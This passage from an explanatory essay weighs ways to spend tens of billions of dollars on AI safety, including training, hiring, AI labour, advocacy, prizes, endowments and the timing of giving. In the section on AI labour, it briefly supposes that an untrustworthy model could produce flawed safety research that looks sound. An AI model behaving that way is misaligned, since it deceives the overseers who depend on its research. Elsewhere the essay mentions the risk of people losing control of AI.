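| $4 billion | 25% | $2 billion | $0.69 billion |
| $8 billion | 12.5% | $4 billion | $0.69 billion |

Each doubling of spending does the same amount of good but costs twice as much as the one before. Raising spending from $1 billion to $8 billion a year would do about as much good as adding $2.1 billion would if every extra dollar did as much good as the first. For a funder willing to accept a quarter as much good from an extra dollar, the field's absorptive capacity would be $4 billion a year, and for one willing to accept an eighth, it would be $8 billion.

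These results depend heavily on the guess. If each doubling cut the value of the next dollar by 30% instead of 50%, the last dollar at $8 billion a year would be worth 34% of today's. If each doubling cut it by 65%, the figure would be 4%.

The $100 billion is just as uncertain, and someone whose judgement Stein-Perlman respected put it at $40 billion. Ransohoff estimated in the same month that Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $150 billion to donate in total, so AI safety would have to receive up to two thirds of that to reach $100 billion. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the founders' pledge is not binding and names no dates or recipients.

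Stein-Perlman concluded that there was about 30 times as much money as AI safety organisations could spend. He assumed that donors' investments would grow fast enough for about $2 billion today to fund $1 billion a year for eight years, which requires returns of roughly 50–100% a year. At 7% a year, the same spending would take about $6 billion, and the surplus would be much smaller, though still large.

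### Building capacity first

The curve describes the field at its current size, and a larger field could spend more before reaching the same point on it. If capacity grows in line with the number of trained people, and that number grows by 25% a year, $4 billion a year would be as useful per dollar in about six years as $1 billion a year is today. At 50% a year, this would take between three and four years. Many proposals therefore start with training, new organisations and more funders.

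The blog The Counterfactual entered one detailed plan in a competition run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *turning risk appetite into impact*, Patel asked how the OpenAI Foundation might use hundreds of billions of dollars to "make AI go well". The plan would train grantmakers through a fellowship and a short course, and pay for recruiters inside research fellowships to find jobs for graduates. It would also expand training for managers, fundraisers and communications staff. The first programme for such generalists, the Generator Residency, planned to take only 15–30 people in its first group.

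GiveDirectly, a charity outside AI safety, has prepared in this way. It sends money to recipients' mobile phones, and it offers those without one a phone for about $15, usually taken out of their first payment. Pollard reports that in 2026 it secured investment in a supply chain for many more phones, so that a shortage would not delay payments if donations rose suddenly. GiveDirectly could identify the shortage and count the phones it needed. In AI safety, the equivalent shortage is of people who can supervise others, and a funder can't secure a supply of them in the same way.

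Hiring managers, funders and training programmes all report a shortage of supervisors, managers and grantmakers, so the evidence for it is fairly good. There is much less evidence about which programmes produce these people. Training more junior researchers could make things worse, because technical fellowships already train more people than the field seems likely to hire. Medical research and physics both trained people for growth that then stopped. A programme that lets experienced researchers practise managing a small team would address the shortage more directly than another introductory fellowship.

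Building capacity alone can't use up billions of dollars either. At an illustrative $100,000 per person, training 2,500 people a year would cost $250 million. This spending is valuable mostly because of what it allows funders to do later.

### Hiring from AI companies

Hiring experienced researchers from AI companies is quicker than training new ones, and it brings in people who can supervise others. The Counterfactual says that most senior machine learning researchers at these companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and that companies once drew researchers out of universities by offering up to five times their salaries. It proposes that philanthropists hire researchers away from the companies in the same way. Hiring 500 researchers at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, not counting computing.

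The universities' experience shows that large pay rises can move researchers, but not how many would move to a nonprofit that matches their pay without offering shares or access to the newest models. Research on inventors found that higher rewards in a field only slightly increase the number of people working in it, and Goolsbee found that much of a rise in research spending can go into higher pay.

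Raises for existing staff could cost more than the new recruits. If a field with 1,000 people earning $200,000 each hires 300 more at $750,000, the newcomers cost $225 million a year. Raising everyone else's pay to match would add $550 million, bringing the total to about $2.6 million a year per newcomer. A funder could limit the raises to people with similar experience, though pay gaps of that size may cause resentment.

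The benefit also depends on what the recruits were doing before. The field gains a safety researcher when a recruit previously worked on making models more powerful, but hiring from a company's safety team mostly moves an existing researcher, and the company may lose someone who could have stopped an unsafe release. Many recruits would also own shares in their old employer, a conflict of interest for any organisation that has to judge that company.

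Pay may matter less after the spring of 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to sell most of their shares. A researcher who has just become rich may not need $1 million a year to change jobs. Funders could attract these people more cheaply with interesting work, good colleagues and enough computing power than by matching their salaries.

### Buying computing power and AI labour

Funders might also buy research without hiring many researchers. AI models already write code, run experiments and draft papers, so funders could pay for computing power and have AI do much of the work. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson consider what would follow if AI could fully replace human staff. The shortage of people that makes organisations so hard to expand would disappear.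 Stein-Perlman thought paying for AI to do research was one of the few uses that might absorb almost any sum, but he doubted that anyone yet knew how to spend $10 billion on it well.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, provides the best evidence on how AI changes research outside AI companies. It surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. If they work 45 hours a week, this is like adding 18% more researchers.

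Faster work at the early stages moved the bottleneck to later ones. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu by Gamble (2026), reports that nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking what AI produced, and reported a shift towards safer research questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. These academics also asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

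The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI takes over a share *f* of the hours in each project and people do the rest, each person can finish at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as many projects. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions, estimates that today's models, fully used, could take over 27–52% of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, according to the Chinese technology publication 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

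| Share of hours AI takes over | Most projects per person, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 27% | 1.4 times |
| 38% | 1.6 times |
| 52% | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Extra computing power doesn't raise these limits unless it helps with the work that people still do. To get ten times as much research from the same staff, a field would need AI to take over 90% of the hours, including most of the checking. All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and the first two rely partly on scientists' self-reports. Models are improving so quickly that figures from 2026 may soon be too low.

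Unlike laboratory scientists, AI safety researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, without growing cells or waiting for patients to recover. But Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating a wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and validation is especially difficult in AI safety. Researchers lack an agreed test for much of the work, and an untrustworthy model might produce flawed safety research that looks sound. Funders paying for AI labour would therefore do the most good by starting with work that a computer or a clear experiment can check, such as finding security flaws or proving that software behaves as intended.

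Another problem is that a nonprofit can buy access only to the models that companies choose to sell, at the prices they set. 新智元 reports that Anthropic staff became 12 times as productive with a model that the company had not released. Some of the nonprofit's money would also go back to the companies it studies.

### Media, advocacy and politics

The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars, and proposes spending most of the money on media and politics. Film studios, advertisers and election campaigns already know how to handle large budgets, so a funder wouldn't have to build a new field first. A major film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. The essay also argues that companies can ignore technical safety methods unless a law requires their use.

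Its main evidence is that Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulation but give the issue little weight when they vote. Voters in the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 put AI near the bottom of 30 issues, with 24% rating it as important, compared with 84% for the cost of living. The essay argues that a large media campaign could turn this weak support into votes, and cites *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media that reached 100 million households on Netflix.

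Another of its examples, *The AI Doc*, suggests the opposite. The film had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, but took $713,480 in American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The essay attributes this to how the film was distributed and recommends designing future films for streaming. That may be right, but *The Social Dilemma* is a famous success chosen from many documentaries, and most others on Netflix presumably reached far fewer people.

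Lobbying also costs less than the essay's headline suggests. The essay reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, that a campaign group linked to OpenAI had $125 million, and that Meta was spending $65 million on state elections. Matching all of this would cost about $300 million. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm spent $310,000 in 2025, so there was plenty of room to grow. But the case for spending billions depends on mass media and elections rather than lobbying.

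American law restricts the political use of charitable money. Charities may not support or oppose candidates. They may lobby, but a charity that uses the standard formula can spend at most $1 million a year on it, whatever its size. Private foundations face tighter rules. Money that Anthropic employees have already put into donor-advised funds can't go to campaigns. According to Olson, Anthropic says its new public benefit fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Charities can pay for documentaries and public education, and donors can support campaigns with money for which they claim no charitable deduction. A donor who wants to spend on politics should therefore decide this before moving shares into a charitable account.

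Money from a few rich donors could also weaken the movement it was meant to build. In *Silicon Valley Can’t See Half the Social Sector* (2026), Jason Lewis, who teaches nonprofit management, argues that unions, congregations and neighbourhood associations have power because their members pay for them and turn up to defend them. Organisations that depend on outside money tend to lose their independence and become more alike. The Counterfactual responds to a related charge, that of faking public support, by saying that its plan would support people with real grievances, such as parents and workers, and would name its donors. That answers the charge but doesn't show that the groups would survive if the donors left.

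One reader of the essay suggested that a team could start by asking a funder for $1 million, spend six months on trials and focus groups, and come back with a plan for $100 million. The first stage would cost little compared with an unsuccessful film, and would give funders some evidence before they committed larger sums.

### Prizes and advance commitments

A prize pays for a result instead of a plan. The funder describes a problem and promises a sum to whoever solves it, so it doesn't need to guess which team will succeed. This saves grantmakers' time and can attract people they would never have met. An advance commitment works similarly, except that the funder promises to buy a product at an agreed price once it exists. The Counterfactual proposes billion-dollar prizes for solving central technical problems, funded with some of any money left after its other plans.

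Prizes have to be large because most competitors will lose. A team that expects to spend $5 million and has a 5% chance of winning needs a prize of at least $100 million to break even on average. It also has to find the $5 million first. AI companies can do this easily and small nonprofits can't, so a large prize might mostly pay companies for work they would have done anyway. Smaller payments for partial results would help nonprofits take part.

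In the best-known precedent, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers expanded production, and hundreds of millions of children have been vaccinated since. But companies already had suitable vaccines on the market or close to it, so the programme is better evidence that a commitment can increase supply than that it can lead to an invention.

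The buyers could also specify what they wanted, because regulators know how to test a vaccine. A prize for "solving alignment" would need judges to decide whether a method will work on models that don't exist yet, and competitors would aim to pass the judges' test. Prizes suit narrower problems, such as building a device that lets countries check how much computing power a data centre is using. The money stays unspent until someone wins, so a prize fund relieves the pressure on a donor to spend quickly but doesn't increase how much research the field can do at once.

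### Endowments and reserves

An endowment can take in almost any sum, since the recipient invests the gift and spends only part of it each year. At a 5% annual payout, an endowment would need $20 billion to support the current $1 billion of yearly spending, and $40 billion to support $2 billion. The Counterfactual proposes an endowment to keep the field running even without new donations.

An endowment would also let an organisation that evaluates AI companies publish a damaging report without worrying that a donor could withdraw its funding. This protection would be weaker if the endowment consisted of AI company shares, so the evaluator would need to sell them.

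At the July debate published by Asterisk, Reich proposed founding new universities or giving to existing ones, which he thought could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. Clara Collier, the magazine's editor, answered that the number of new students was falling and that small experimental colleges were already struggling. Her objection applies less to a research institute inside an existing university, but an institute would still need people to lead it, and the university might use the gift to fund existing work under a new name.

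Permanent institutions are a poor way to meet a deadline. An endowment that pays out 5% a year spends only about a quarter of its original value in five years. Its founders also write their current priorities into its rules, even though the field's questions change every few months. *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition* objects to relying on private institutions at all. It argues that philanthropy can't replace a capable state and prefers a public investment fund like Norway's oil fund.

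A reserve is smaller than an endowment and is meant to be spent. There is also better evidence for a reserve, because the freeze in NIH's budget and the collapse of FTX both show what happens when a field suddenly loses money. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed stabilisation payments for this reason. If a field spending $2 billion a year lost 30% of its income for three years, it would need $1.8 billion to avoid cuts. Funders could save that amount in a year or two from money that the field can't yet use well.

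### Giving now or later

All of these plans depend on when donors want to spend. MacAskill, who in 2022 thought effective altruists were spending too little, now argues that large donors should save most of their money for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In the Forethought conversation, he and Davidson say that donors who take this possibility seriously should expect their investments to grow 10 to 100 times. They add that funders will by then be able to expand good projects by using AI labour instead of hiring, and that they shouldn't treat powerful AI as a hard deadline for spending.

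Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an essay also published by Manifund, reports that a draft of MacAskill's argument recommended that a large donor give about 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30–50%. If the owners of Stein-Perlman's whole $100 billion followed this advice, they would give about $1.4 billion a year at MacAskill's rate, which is more than the field was spending, and $9–14 billion a year at Carol N's, which is well beyond the range of the table above. Carol N doesn't expect AI safety charities to use all of that, and points to the roughly $20 billion that campaigns would spend on the 2026 American elections.

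Carol N's best argument for giving now is that other donors will also have more to give later. Most people who expect AI to transform the economy already own AI shares, so if those shares rise tenfold, everyone's donations rise together. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of a field's money. If that donor waits until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, and other donors are by then giving $1 trillion a year, the donor will supply about 1%.

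The earlier model can include this effect. Suppose a donor's investments grow by a factor of *R*, the field's yearly spending by a factor of *G*, and its capacity by a factor of *C*. The value of the next dollar then changes by a factor of *C*/*G*, so a dollar saved today will achieve *R* × *C*/*G* times as much as a dollar spent today. The cases below assume that investments triple (*R* = 3) and that the field's spending rises from $1 billion to $8 billion a year (*G* = 8).

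| What happens to capacity | Growth in capacity | Value of saving a dollar, compared with spending it now |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1 time | 0.4 |
| The field doubles in size | 2 times | 0.75 |
| AI labour removes most of the hiring limit | 10 times | 3.75 |

Waiting is better only in the last case, so the disagreement is mostly about AI labour. High investment returns can't settle the disagreement, because they also increase how much other donors can give. MacAskill himself worries that expanding philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which more AI thinking could not speed up. If so, capacity would grow much less than tenfold.

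The returns may also be lower than he expects. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which households save more because they expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they control later. In the model, one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to 10–16%. Even at 16%, money takes more than 15 years to grow tenfold. MacAskill and Davidson reply that market prices don't yet reflect what is coming. That is possible, but a donor who relies on it is betting heavily against other investors.

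Saved money might also be useless when the time comes. People could lose control of AI, governments could seize or redistribute wealth, or the important decisions could already have been made. In the third case in the table, spending now is better if the chance that money will still matter is below about 27%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in replies to Carol N, thinks saving is a serious mistake because by then humanity will either have lost or have plenty of money for the problem. Carol N points out that MacAskill is less focused on survival. He thinks that if humanity survives, some futures will be far better than others, and that money spent during the explosion could help determine which one happens.

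Reich adds a reason to spend early that doesn't depend on disaster. If AI brings the abundance that its developers predict within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity by then. Another reason to start early is that some work takes years however much money is available. Another reply to Carol N gives the examples of growing crops under conditions like a nuclear winter and building trial factories.

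The two sides agree more than their figures suggest. MacAskill says spending now often does the most good when it lets donors give more, faster and more effectively during the crucial period. Berger wants donors with cash to fill current gaps and build organisations that can use later donations. Jeff Kaufman gave the same reason for his own donations in a post read on the EA Forum Podcast (2026). All three would pay now for people who can manage research or judge grants. They disagree about how much to spend on other projects while those people gain experience.

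### Which limits the proposals address

| Proposal | Limit it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build capacity first | Too few managers, founders and grantmakers | Fairly good that the shortage exists, weak on which programmes fix it |
| Hire from AI companies at company pay | Too few experienced researchers | Moderate that pay moves people, but also that much of the money goes into raises |
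| Buy computing power and AI labour | Too few research hours | Good for early stages of research, weak for judging safety work |
| Pay for media, advocacy and politics | The small size of the research field | Weak, mostly selected examples and comparisons of spending |
| Offer prizes and advance commitments | Funders' difficulty in picking winners | Moderate where a clear test exists, very weak elsewhere |
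| Endow institutions | Low yearly capacity and dependence on donors | Weak for research value, though the arithmetic of steady income is simple |
| Hold reserves | Sudden losses of income | Good that such losses do harm, limited on how well reserves work |
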